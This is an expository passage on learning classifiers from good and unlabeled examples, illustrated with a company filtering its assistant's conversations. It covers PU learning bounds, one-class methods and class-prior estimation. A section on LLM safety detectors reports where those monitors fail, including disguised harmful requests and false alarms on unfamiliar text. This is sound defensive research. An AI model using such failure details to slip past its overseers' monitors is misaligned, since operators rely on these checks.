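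The method doesn't need the class prior π or the label frequency c, but one of the candidate rules must separate good from bad perfectly. A rule that uses only the topic cannot do this in the company's log, because both topics contain good and bad conversations. A rule that uses the full text of a conversation might. The labels must also be correct, since a single bad conversation marked as good forces the learner to accept it.

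How much data a learner needs depends on how the labeled positives arose. In the table, d is the VC dimension of the class of rules and ε is the tolerated error rate. The entries show how the sufficient sample sizes grow, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Labeled positives | Number of labeled positives | Number of unlabeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Selected completely at random (SCAR) | d/ε | d/ε |
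| Selected at random (SAR) | d/(rε) | d/ε |
| From a shifted source | d/(r²ε) | d/ε + (√k/γ)ᵏ/(πε) |

Under SAR, r describes the most underrepresented kind of positive. It is that kind's share of the labeled positives divided by its share of all positives. Sensitive conversations make up 50% of the acceptable conversations but only 20% of the marked ones when users mark unevenly, so r is 0.4. The company then needs about 2.5 times as many marks as under SCAR, but no additional unlabeled data. Uneven marking ruined the Elkan-Noto correction, but this method tolerates it as long as every kind of good conversation gets some marks.

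The last row covers labeled positives that may look unlike anything in the log, such as demonstrations that experts wrote in their own style. The rule that is right for the log might reject some of these, so the learner should not have to accept them all. Mansouri and Ben-David divide the space of possible examples into small boxes, discard every labeled positive whose box contains no unlabeled example, and then apply the same method. In that row, k is the number of features, and examples closer together than the margin γ always have the same label. With ten features scaled from 0 to 1 and a margin of 0.5, there are about 100 million boxes, and the method needs enough unlabeled data to fill the ones that matter. They also proved that the amount of data any method needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features, although much more slowly than the number of boxes.

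These bounds assume that the labeled and unlabeled data were collected separately, but the company has a single log. Every candidate rule accepts all 1,500 marked conversations, so the same rule is chosen whether we count over the unmarked conversations or the whole log.

### When no rule fits perfectly

Conversations that look the same to a classifier can differ in quality, so usually even the best rule makes some errors. The learner then has to weigh rejected positives against accepted unlabeled examples. Mansouri and Ben-David have it pick the rule with the lowest value of

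(share of unlabeled examples accepted) + w · (share of labeled positives rejected)

where w is a weight. If the learner knows π and labeling is SCAR, the right weight is 2π. To see this, let m be the share of positives that a rule rejects and f the share of negatives it accepts. The rule accepts a share π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f of a random unlabeled sample. Adding 2πm gives

π + [πm + (1 − π)f]

The bracketed part is the rule's overall error rate, and π is the same for every rule, so the rule with the fewest errors has the lowest score. The learner now needs on the order of d/ε² examples of each type instead of d/ε. For an error tolerance of 5%, that is 20 times as many, ignoring constants and logarithms.

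If the learner does not know π, more data may not help. Imagine that all conversations look identical to the classifier and 60% are acceptable. The best rule accepts everything and is wrong 40% of the time. If only 40% are acceptable, the best rule rejects everything and is also wrong 40% of the time. The labeled and unlabeled examples look the same in both cases, so whatever the learner decides, it is wrong 60% of the time in one of them. That is 1.5 times the error of the best rule. In general, the factor is

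max(π, 1 − π) / min(π, 1 − π)

Mansouri and Ben-David proved that no learner can guarantee a smaller factor without further information. They also proved that a weight of 1 achieves the current factor, apart from a small term that shrinks with more data.

The factor grows quickly as bad behavior becomes rarer, reaching 19 at π = 0.95. If the best available rule is wrong about 1% of conversations, the learned rule is then guaranteed only to be wrong about no more than 19%. A rule that accepts everything would be wrong about 5%, which is better than that guarantee, although it would catch no bad conversations.

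A rough guess at π removes most of this penalty. A weight of 1 amounts to guessing that π is 0.5. If the company guesses 0.9 when π is actually 0.95 and sets the weight to twice its guess, the factor falls from 19 to about 1.12. The guarantee for the same 1% rule is then about 1.1%, plus the small term for limited data. Reading a random sample of conversations would often give a good enough guess.

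### Unlabeled conversations from another source

A company with little traffic, or with strict privacy rules, may have to borrow unlabeled conversations from another product or a public collection. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, examined how different the borrowed data can be. They require that nothing common in the company's own traffic is too rare in the borrowed data. For every set S of possible conversations,

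(share of own traffic in S) ≤ (1/σ) · (share of borrowed data in S)^(1/q)

for known constants σ and q, where σ is between 0 and 1 and q is at least 1. If half the borrowed conversations resemble the company's traffic and the other half are arbitrary, this holds with σ = 0.5 and q = 1.

Under this assumption, a learner can learn any class with a finite VC dimension that contains a correct rule for the company's traffic. When q is 1, the number of examples needed grows with d/(εσ)². But choosing the rule that accepts the fewest unlabeled examples no longer works. Say the borrowed data contain 900 spam messages of a kind that never reaches the company's assistant and 100 insulting conversations of a kind that does. If each candidate rule can reject one of these groups but not both, the method picks the rule that rejects the spam and accepts the insults, which are the only bad conversations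 the company faces.

Lee and colleagues solve this by repeating the search. After the first round, the learner sets aside the spam it rejected and searches the remaining conversations. This time, the rule that rejects the insults has the lowest count. The final classifier accepts a conversation only if the rules from every round accept it. The labeled positives must still be a random sample of the good conversations in the company's own traffic, so borrowed data do not correct for users rarely marking sensitive ones.

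## Drawing a boundary from good examples alone

Some companies have no unlabeled conversations they can trust, whether their own or borrowed. Even a large log may be little help against people who attack a model, since they can switch to methods that no old log contains. Without unlabeled data, the company in the example would have only its 1,500 marked conversations. Good examples alone cannot rule out a rule that accepts too much, so one-class methods select the smallest region that holds most of the good examples.

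### The smallest region that holds most good answers

Suppose the company wants to accept 95% of good conversations. It turns each conversation into a point, for instance by using a model to compute an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Many regions contain 95% of the good points. In the smallest such region, good points are denser everywhere inside than anywhere outside. Otherwise the company could swap a sparse patch inside for a denser patch outside and contain the same share of good points in less space.

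The smallest region is therefore a density level set, the set of all points x with p(x) > τ, where p is the density of good examples and τ is a threshold. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point outside this set. The approach assumes that most good examples fit into a small part of the space.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, worked out when this region is also the best classifier. Let g be the density of negatives. The classifier with the fewest errors accepts x when

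π · p(x) > (1 − π) · g(x)

Both densities are relative to a reference measure, which sets how much each part of the space counts. If negatives are spread evenly over the reference measure, g(x) is 1 everywhere and the rule becomes p(x) > (1 − π)/π. This is a level set, with a threshold of about 0.67 when π is 0.6. Otherwise, the best rule depends on the ratio of p to g, and the good examples carry no information about g.

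Say the company's conversations fall into three kinds that take up equal space. The table gives three possible locations for the 4,000 bad conversations, with rounded numbers.

| Kind of conversation | Good | Bad, if spread evenly | Bad, if mostly common | Bad, if all rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3,000 | 1,333 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Less common | 2,700 | 1,333 | 400 | 0 |
| Rare | 300 | 1,333 | 0 | 4,000 |

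A one-class method uses only the column of good conversations. To keep 95% of them in the least space, it accepts the common and less common kinds and rejects the rare kind. It therefore always rejects 300 good conversations, a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the bad conversations are spread evenly, two thirds of them pass, and no other choice of kinds would make fewer errors. If the bad conversations are mostly common, all 4,000 pass, and the company would have made fewer errors by accepting everything. If they are all rare, none pass. The 95% target fixes the false-alarm rate, but the share of bad conversations that pass can still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

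More good examples would not narrow that range. Steinwart and colleagues know of no way to estimate, from a test set of good examples, how far a fitted region is from the true level set, and they strongly believe that none exists. A company can instead measure the error against artificial negatives drawn from the reference measure. This also justifies the old trick of generating such negatives and training an ordinary two-class method on them.

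The method depends on the quality of the artificial negatives. If the company used random strings of letters, the classifier would learn to tell English from gibberish and would accept any fluent reply. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that the level-set reasoning does not seem to extend to deep image detectors when the anomalies are natural images. Natural images are a tiny fraction of possible pixel grids, much as bad answers are a tiny fraction of possible texts.

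Even the choice of scale can affect the boundary. Suppose half of all good responses have 10 to 100 words and the other half have 100 to 1,000. Measured in words, the range of short responses is a tenth as wide, so a method that finds the smallest region favors them. On a logarithmic scale, both ranges are equally wide, so the method no longer favors short responses.

### Fitting the boundary

Estimating a density is hard when each example has thousands of features. Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, looked instead for a function that is positive inside the region and negative outside it. Their one-class support vector machine solves this problem:

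minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ

subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here n is the number of good examples, and φ maps each one into a space where a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one in the original space. The method accepts x if its score, w · φ(x), is at least ρ. Keeping ‖w‖ small and ρ large pushes the boundary away from the origin, which stands in for the missing negative examples. Each ξᵢ is the amount by which example i's score falls short of ρ. The setting ν is the largest share of training examples that the boundary may leave out, so ν = 0.05 allows at most 75 of the company's 1,500.

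Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, draw the smallest sphere around the good examples:

minimize R² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The sphere has center a and radius R, ξᵢ measures how far example i lies outside it, and C sets the penalty for leaving an example outside. The popular Gaussian kernel corresponds to a φ that gives every example the same length. With this kernel and C = 1/(νn), the method finds the same boundary as the one-class support vector machine. Tax and Duin's version can also use a few known negatives to tighten the sphere.

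Both methods need someone to choose φ in advance. In 2018, a team led by Lukas Ruff replaced it with a neural network F that learns its own features, in a method called Deep SVDD. The survey *One-Class Classification* (2021) gives its objective as

minimize R² + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, ‖F(xᵢ) − c‖² − R²) + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

The center c is fixed before training. The middle term penalizes examples outside the sphere, and the last penalizes large weights Wˡ in each layer l. When nearly all the training data are good, a simpler version drops R and minimizes the average squared distance to c. The developer then picks a distance cutoff.

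Training can fail because the network can bring every good example close to c by mapping every input there. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) gives the simplest case, in which all the weights are zero. The network's output is then the same for every input, and if that output equals c, the loss is zero. Good and bad conversations then get the same score. A two-class method would penalize this solution using labeled negatives, which a one-class method lacks.

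The 2018 design avoids the worst cases by choosing a different c and by omitting bias terms, the constants a layer adds to its output, because they could produce c regardless of the input. It also avoids activation functions that level off, since a unit stuck at its maximum acts like a constant. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) lifts these restrictions and instead penalizes the network when its outputs vary too little within a batch, or trains it with injected noise. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among the defects of Deep SVDD. A network that avoids collapse can still draw a poor boundary. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) shows a learned sphere that is mostly empty, which leaves room for bad examples to land inside.

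### Unusual is not the same as bad

When a detector wrongly flags 5% of good answers overall, nearly all of those false alarms can fall on certain kinds of answer. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, sorted safe examples into clusters and applied a single threshold that flagged 5% of the examples overall. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold flagged no examples in 71 of the 98 clusters, but more than half of the examples in each of 7 others.

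Uneven marking makes this worse. When users mark everyday conversations four times as readily as sensitive ones, only 300 of the company's 1,500 marks are on sensitive conversations. A boundary that accepts 95% of the marked conversations rejects 75 of them. If all 75 are sensitive, the boundary rejects a quarter of good sensitive conversations, or 750 of 3,000. The true false-alarm rate is then 12.5%, but the company measures 5%.

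Bad answers can also look normal. Ruff and colleagues use "semantic anomaly" for an example that differs from normal ones in meaning but may resemble them in its raw features, such as a dog with cat-like fur when the normal examples are cats. Similarly, an answer that gives ten times the safe dose of a medicine may differ from a correct answer by one zero. Only features that capture the error can separate the two answers, and training without examples of errors does little to produce such features.

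Training a generative model on good examples and rejecting inputs to which it assigns low probability can fail badly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of image they were trained on. The models seemed to capture low-level statistics rather than meaning. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

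A biased coin helps explain why. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. Any particular sequence with exactly 70 heads is about 100 billion times less probable. But so many sequences have roughly 70 heads that nearly every real set of 100 tosses produces one of them, and 100 heads in a row would be suspicious.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test on this distinction. It checks whether the likelihood of new inputs is typical of the training data, rather than high, and it detected the foreign data in several of the hard cases. Even a perfect model of the coin gives 100 heads the highest probability, which is a counterexample to the view in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) that a good approximation of the true distribution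 would give foreign data low likelihood. A typicality test would catch an oddly repetitive response but could miss a fluent wrong answer, because its likelihood can be ordinary.

### Detectors for language models

Two studies from 2026 trained detectors for language models on safe text only. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) used about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections. Its detector, T3, embeds each prompt with three different models and measures the prompt's position relative to its nearest neighbors. A one-class support vector machine or a Gaussian mixture, which models a density as a sum of bell-shaped clusters, then learns which measurements are normal for safe prompts.

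The usual score for such detectors is the AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe example looks more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On six collections of toxic or hateful text, T3 with the support vector machine scored 0.96 to 0.99. DuoGuard, a classifier trained on labeled harmful text, scored 0.79 to 0.89, and Google's Perspective API scored 0.92 to 0.98.

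These comparisons favor T3 because the safe examples came from the same collections of instructions as its training data, while the harmful ones came from other sources, such as social media posts. A detector could score well just by flagging text that isn't written like an instruction. On BeaverTails and XSTest, where harmful prompts read more like ordinary requests, the two versions of T3 scored only 0.58 to 0.73, while DuoGuard scored 0.84 and 0.85. T3 scored 0.98 against an attack that rewrites harmful requests as innocent study questions. Ganguly and colleagues take this as evidence that it can detect disguised harmful requests, but it may have been detecting the style of the rewriting.

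The test closest to the company's problem used pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people had preferred one response to the other. Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred responses as normal and the rejected ones as anomalies. T3 scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, and so did every other method they tried, including existing safety classifiers. They blame the data, because many preferred responses contain toxic text. But they found that the embeddings of preferred and rejected responses were nearly identical. With embeddings that similar, a one-class detector would fail even on clean data.

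Chen and colleagues instead recorded the model's internal activations at the end of each response and passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few active features out of thousands. They grouped about 206,000 safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and scored new examples by how poorly they fit the nearest cluster. One version, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns which features matter in each cluster. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, with both safe and unsafe examples.

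The unsafe test data were requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. The table shows the range of results across the five larger models (8 to 26 billion parameters).

| Detector | Trained on | AUROC | Unsafe examples caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Safe and unsafe | 0.97–0.99 | 91–96% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | Safe only | 0.90–0.92 | 45–72% |
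| Gaussian mixture | Safe only | 0.86–0.94 | 38–73% |
| One-class support vector machine | Safe only | 0.83–0.89 | 19–69% |
| Deep SVDD | Safe only | 0.39–0.67 | 2–12% |

Although the gap in AUROC looks small, the rates in the last column would make a large difference to the company. LearnedMask-LoRA would let through between 1,100 and 2,200 of its 4,000 bad conversations, compared with about 150 to 380 for the linear probe. The probe was trained on the kinds of unsafe examples that appear in the test, so the gap might be smaller for a new kind of attack. LearnedMask-LoRA also has only a slight edge over the simpler Gaussian mixture, which did better on two of the five models.

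Harmless but unfamiliar text was a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues added two harmless datasets absent from training, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help. A simpler version of their detector, FreqMask-KM, wrongly flagged between 12% and 92% of this text, depending on the model. They warn that so many false alarms may lead an operator to loosen the threshold and let more unsafe text through, and they advise against using such detectors on their own.

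Chen and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance with a small labeled sample. Unsafe examples and unfamiliar harmless ones tended to fall into different clusters, so the researchers used the sample to rescale the scores within each cluster. With labels for 1% of the unsafe and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless examples, at least several hundred of each, FreqMask-KM wrongly flagged at most 4% of the unfamiliar text. On tests that included this text, its AUROC had ranged from 0.27 to 0.75 across the six models, and it rose to at least 0.96 on all of them. LearnedMask-LoRA, rescaled in the same way, beat the linear probe on every model. Even about ten labels of each kind raised the AUROC of FreqMask-KM to between 0.73 and 0.89. But the labeled unsafe examples came from the same benchmarks as the test examples, so these gains may not carry over to new kinds of bad behavior.

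## Estimating how much of the unlabeled data is good

A company with a usable log can learn from the unmarked conversations as well as the good examples, but most methods for doing so need the class prior π or the label frequency c. Either can be calculated from the other, because c is the marked share of the log, here 15%, divided by π.

Mansouri and Ben-David observe that most work in the field assumes that π is known, that the labels are a fair sample of the positives, or both. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) still takes π as known and suggests estimating it from the same data when it is unknown. Such an estimate depends on assumptions about the bad conversations, which nobody has labeled.

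### Why the data may not reveal the answer

Let P be the distribution of good conversations and N the distribution of bad ones, so that the company's log is 60% P and 40% N. Now define a different bad distribution, N', that is 20% P and 80% N. A log that is 50% P and 50% N' is exactly the same log:

0.5P + 0.5N' = 0.5P + 0.1P + 0.4N = 0.6P + 0.4N

In the second account, 5,000 conversations are good and 5,000 are bad, but 1,000 of the bad ones look just like good ones in every recorded feature. This account also fits the marks if users mark 30% of good conversations instead of 25%. More data of the same kind would fit both accounts equally well. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formula, which produces a matching bad distribution for every value of π below the true one.

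The data do set an upper limit. Suppose the marks are a fair sample of good conversations, and one kind of conversation makes up 30% of the log and 50% of the marks. Half of all good conversations are then of this kind. If π were 0.7, there would be 3,500 good conversations of this kind, but the log contains only 3,000. The largest possible π is 30/50, or 0.6. In general, the limit is the smallest value, over all kinds of conversation, of

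(share of the log) / (share of the marked conversations)

*Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) says that all the popular estimators that make no assumption about the shape of the distributions estimate this limit and use it as the value of π. That is correct if the kind of conversation that sets the limit is entirely good. If 300 of those 3,000 conversations were bad, that kind would have 45% of the marks, and the estimate would be 30/45, or 67%.

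*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) shows that the limit equals π divided by the share of good examples in the purest kind, here 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. The error is always upward, so a company that trusts the estimate will underestimate how many bad conversations it has. The error can be large. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the estimators return 0.7 when the true share is 0.5.

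### Assumptions that restore an answer

Bekker and Davis rank the assumptions that make π identifiable, meaning only one value of π fits the data. The strongest is that the two classes do not overlap, so an example's features always determine whether it is good. This is implausible for conversations, since even qualified reviewers can disagree about the same text.

A weaker assumption is that at least one region, called an anchor set, contains only positive examples. Whether this is plausible depends on what the company means by "bad". If it means harmful, requests to convert ounces to grams probably come close to being all good. If it means wrong or unhelpful, even simple requests sometimes go badly. Small impurities are tolerable when bad conversations are common, since using a region that is 97% good would raise the company's estimate of the good share only from 60% to 62%.

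The weakest assumption on the list is irreducibility, which says that the bad distribution is not itself a mixture containing the good one. N' violates it because a fifth of N' is P. Irreducibility requires regions where the share of good data comes as close to 100% as one likes, but no region has to reach 100%. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) points out that it can hold even when the classes overlap everywhere. For example, it holds for two bell curves with different centers if the positive curve is at least as wide as the negative one. But without an anchor set, an estimator may approach the right answer arbitrarily slowly.

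Irreducibility fails when every example leaves at least some minimum amount of doubt, such as a 1% chance of being negative. Zhu and colleagues describe three such cases:

- In marketing, a limited list of facts about a customer always leaves some such doubt about a purchase.
- In radiation detection, background radiation can make up part of the signal at every energy that the source emits.
- In public health, people of every description may under-report conditions such as smoking, so every profile leaves real doubt about whether a person will report one.

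Conversations resemble the marketing case if answers can fail for reasons the text does not show, such as code breaking on the user's machine. If every kind of answer has at least a 5% chance of failing this way, the estimate is too high by a factor of at least 1/0.95. If some marks are mistaken, the good distribution must not contain the bad one either, according to *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016).

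Nobody can check irreducibility directly without a sample of negatives. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026) replace it with an assumption they can test on the available data in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*. They look for two features that are unrelated within one class, such as the bad examples. The features are usually correlated in the mixture because both differ between good and bad examples. They try different values of π, subtract the corresponding amount of the good distribution from the mixture, and pick the value at which the correlation disappears.

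On four datasets constructed to violate irreducibility, this method missed the true share by 1 to 5 percentage points on average, compared with 3 to 15 points for three older estimators. But those datasets were also built to satisfy the new assumption. A suitable pair of features could be hard to find for conversations, since length, topic and style tend to be related to one another within both good and bad answers.

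### Four estimators

The methods below estimate the share of good examples in whatever mixture they receive. For the company's whole log, that share is π, which is 60%. For the 8,500 unmarked conversations alone, it is 52.9%. The first three methods assume SCAR.

Elkan and Noto train a classifier to distinguish marked from unmarked examples, then average its scores on marked examples held out from training. A conversation that is certainly good should score c, the rate at which users mark good conversations, so the average estimates c. If 15% of all conversations are marked and the average is 0.25, then π, the share of all conversations that are good, is 0.15/0.25, or 60%.

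The average equals c only if the features identify every good conversation with certainty. If the features make good conversations 80% likely to be good on average, the average score is 0.20 and the estimate of π rises to 75%. A classifier that learned nothing would score every conversation at 0.15, and the company would conclude that all its conversations are good. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, note that this method would be wrong even with unlimited data unless the classes are completely separate.

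**Kernel mean embedding.** Ramaswamy and colleagues avoid training a classifier. A kernel, which measures how similar two examples are, places each example at a point in a high-dimensional space, and the average of the points represents a whole distribution. If F is the mixture, the bad distribution is

N = λF + (1 − λ)P, where λ = 1/(1 − π)

The method starts at the average for good examples and moves in a straight line through the average for the mixture and beyond. While λ is at or below its true value, the point it reaches is the average of some possible distribution. Above that value, some kinds of example would need a negative share to produce the point, and the point moves away from the set of possible averages. For the company, this starts at λ = 2.5. The algorithm searches for the λ at which the distance from the point to the set starts to rise steeply.

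With an anchor set, the estimate converges to the true value. The method did about as well as or better than competing methods on five of six standard datasets, but it has trouble with complex or large data. Kumar and Lambert report that the public code crashed on their larger datasets.

**The best bin.** Garg and colleagues also train a classifier to separate positive from unlabeled examples, but they use only its highest scores:

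1. Score a held-out set of positives and a held-out set of unlabeled examples.
2. For each cutoff, divide the share of unlabeled examples above it by the share of positives above it.
3. Choose the cutoff where this ratio plus a margin for sampling error is smallest, and report the ratio.

Suppose 40% of the company's good conversations score above some cutoff and no bad ones do. Then 24% of the log is above the cutoff, and dividing 24% by 40% gives the correct estimate, 60%. If 5% of the bad conversations also score above the cutoff, the share of the log above it rises to 26% and the estimate to 65%. A higher cutoff might exclude those bad conversations, but it would leave fewer examples to count. The margin in step 3 balances these two problems.

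An iterated version discards the unlabeled examples that look most positive, in proportion to the current estimate, then retrains the classifier to distinguish the labeled positives from the remaining unlabeled examples and estimates again. The table shows the errors Garg and colleagues report for each method, in percentage points, when the true share of positives was 50%.

| Estimator | Film reviews | Handwritten digits | Photographs in two groups | Cats and dogs |
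|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 12.0 | 8.0 | 19.2 | 22.6 |
| Kernel mean embedding | not tested | 2.9 | 16.8 | 33.1 |
| Best bin | 1.1 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Best bin, iterated | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 7.8 |

Of these datasets, the film reviews are the most like conversations, and an error of one point would satisfy most developers. But a review usually makes clear whether the critic liked the film, while a bad answer can read much like a good one. The average-score and best-bin figures are also too optimistic, because the researchers used true labels to decide when to stop training. The iterated version did not need true labels for this, but it still depends on a good classifier. With a simpler network on the grouped photographs, its estimate was off by 22.5 points.

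**Clustering for uneven labels.** All three methods can go badly wrong when users mark some kinds of good conversation more often than others. In the earlier example, users marked 40% of acceptable everyday conversations and 10% of acceptable sensitive ones. If some kind of everyday conversation is always acceptable, the best-bin method would take 40% as the label frequency and estimate π at 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%. This estimate is too low, so the upper limit no longer holds either.

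Kumar and Lambert's method, PULSNAR, divides the positives into groups within which labeling is roughly even:

1. Train a classifier on labeled and unlabeled examples, and note which features it relies on.
2. Cluster the labeled positives by those features, giving the most useful ones more weight.
3. For each cluster, train a new classifier to separate its members from all the unlabeled examples.
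4. Find the largest share of that cluster's score distribution that fits inside the unlabeled one.
5. Add up the shares.

If the clusters matched the two topics and each topic included a kind of conversation that is always good, the company would estimate that 21% of its unmarked conversations are good everyday ones and 32% are good sensitive ones, which adds up to the correct 53%. It needs the always-good kinds to learn how often users mark good conversations on each topic.

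Kumar and Lambert tested PULSNAR on synthetic data with five subtypes of positive, equally common among the labeled examples but in a ratio of 1:2:4:8:16 among the hidden ones. They also used six real datasets with artificially uneven labels. Only PULSNAR came close to the true share of positives in the unlabeled data throughout, while methods that assume SCAR usually gave low estimates on the real datasets once that share reached 15%. However, PULSNAR's clustering step always produces at least two clusters, so on evenly labeled data it can count the same hidden positives twice. It also misses hidden positives that resemble no labeled example, such as good legal advice when users never mark any.

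### Judging a random sample

The company could instead draw 200 conversations at random from the log and have qualified people judge them. If 120 are acceptable, the estimate of π is 60%, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 percentage points either way. Drawing all 200 from the unmarked conversations would reduce the margin to about 6 points, if the company trusts its marks. Neither version requires SCAR, irreducibility or a classifier. An estimator may get closer on a favorable dataset, but the company has no way to tell from the marks and unmarked conversations whether its dataset is one of those.

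The other 80 conversations now have reliable "bad" labels, so the company also has negatives it can use to test a classifier or help train one. A developer who can do this labeling no longer has a pure positive-unlabeled problem, so it makes sense to ask early whether bad labels are really unavailable or just haven't been collected.

The estimate mainly requires expert time. Judging 200 conversations at five minutes each takes about 17 hours, and those about medication or legal disputes may need a pharmacist or a lawyer. Privacy rules may forbid anyone from reading the conversations at all. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many judgments. A margin of one percentage point would require judging about 4,800 of the 10,000 conversations, or about 9,200 from a much larger log.

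The company can get a more precise estimate from a small number of judgments by combining them with an estimator. Zhu and colleagues prove that multiplying the upper limit by the purity of the region that sets it gives the true π. In the earlier case, the limit was 67%. If reviewers read 50 conversations from the purest kind and found 45 acceptable, the corrected estimate would be 0.67 × 0.9, or about 60%. The uncertainty from those 50 judgments is about 6 points, compared with 14 for 50 conversations drawn from the whole log. However, this method relies on SCAR again, and reviewers would find only five bad conversations.

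*Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) uses a similar region to estimate how often positives get labels. Its algorithm requests labels for examples that every remaining candidate rule accepts, and counts how many requests return a label. A company could similarly ask users to rate conversations it is sure are good, although people may respond to a request more often than they press a button unprompted.

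### When bad behavior is rare

If a company's assistant is already good, 99% of the conversations in its log may be acceptable, which leaves 100 bad ones in a log of 10,000. Estimating π at 98% implies 200 bad conversations, and estimating it at 100% implies none. A one-point error, which would hardly matter if π were 60%, therefore either doubles the estimated amount of bad behavior or reduces it to zero, and a classifier trained with that estimate reproduces the error.

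None of the estimators above is reliably that precise. The kernel method cannot return 99%, because Ramaswamy and colleagues stop its search at 90%. For the best-bin method, suppose the company has 1,500 marks, holds them all out for the estimate, and finds a perfectly pure bin containing 40% of good conversations. Chance variation in how many marks fall in the bin would still move the estimate by up to about 6 points in either direction. Slight impurity also raises the estimate. If the purest kind of conversation is 99.5% good, the upper limit is 0.99/0.995, or about 99.5%, and the estimate misses about half of the bad behavior.

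Kumar and Lambert found the same difficulty with rare positives. When only 1% of the unlabeled examples were positive, DEDPUL, an established estimator, estimated at least 2% on every dataset with even labeling. Their own estimator for even labeling was closer, but its relative error also grew as positives became rarer.

Random sampling remains unbiased when only 1% of conversations are bad, but a precise estimate takes many judgments. A sample of 200 conversations would contain two bad ones on average and none 13% of the time. If it contained two, the 95% interval for the bad share would run from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Estimating a 1% share to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 judgments from a large log. The reviewers must also be extremely accurate, because if they wrongly reject one good conversation in a hundred, the bad share will appear to be about 2% however many conversations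 they read.

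## Training a classifier or reward model on good and unlabeled examples

Once the company has an estimate of π, it needs no labeled bad examples to work out how many bad conversations a classifier accepts. Suppose a classifier accepts 6,200 of the 10,000 conversations in the log and 90% of the marked ones. If the marks are a fair sample of good conversations and π is 0.6, the classifier accepts about 90% of the 6,000 good conversations, or 5,400. The other 800 it accepts must be bad. The log contains 4,000 bad conversations, so the classifier accepts 20% of them.

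The answer depends heavily on π:

| Assumed π | Good conversations accepted | Bad conversations accepted | All bad conversations | Share of bad ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,500 | 1,700 | 5,000 | 34% |
| 0.6 | 5,400 | 800 | 4,000 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 6,300 | −100 | 3,000 | −3% |

The last row is impossible, so π cannot be 0.7 if the marks are representative. With these data, it can be at most 0.62/0.9, or about 0.69.

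Both percentages should come from conversations held out of training. They also need fairly large samples, because the method subtracts one uncertain number from another. With 300 held-out marks and 2,000 held-out conversations, the 20% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points even if π is exactly right.

### The unbiased risk

Training uses the same subtraction, but with a loss, a number that measures how wrong a classifier's score is for an example. The average loss over the whole population is called the risk. In 2014, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to estimate it without negatives. Three averages are available from the data:

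- A is the loss on labeled positives when the right answer is "good".
- B is the loss on the same positives if the right answer were "bad".
- U is the loss on a sample of the whole population if the right answer were always "bad".

Let D be the loss on negatives, which the company cannot measure. The population is a mixture of positives and negatives, so

U = πB + (1 − π)D

and therefore (1 − π)D = U − πB. The risk is πA + (1 − π)D, which becomes

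πA + U − πB

If the loss counts errors, the classifier above has A = 0.1, B = 0.9 and U = 0.62. Its risk is 0.06 + 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.14, so it misclassifies about 14% of conversations. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many random samples.

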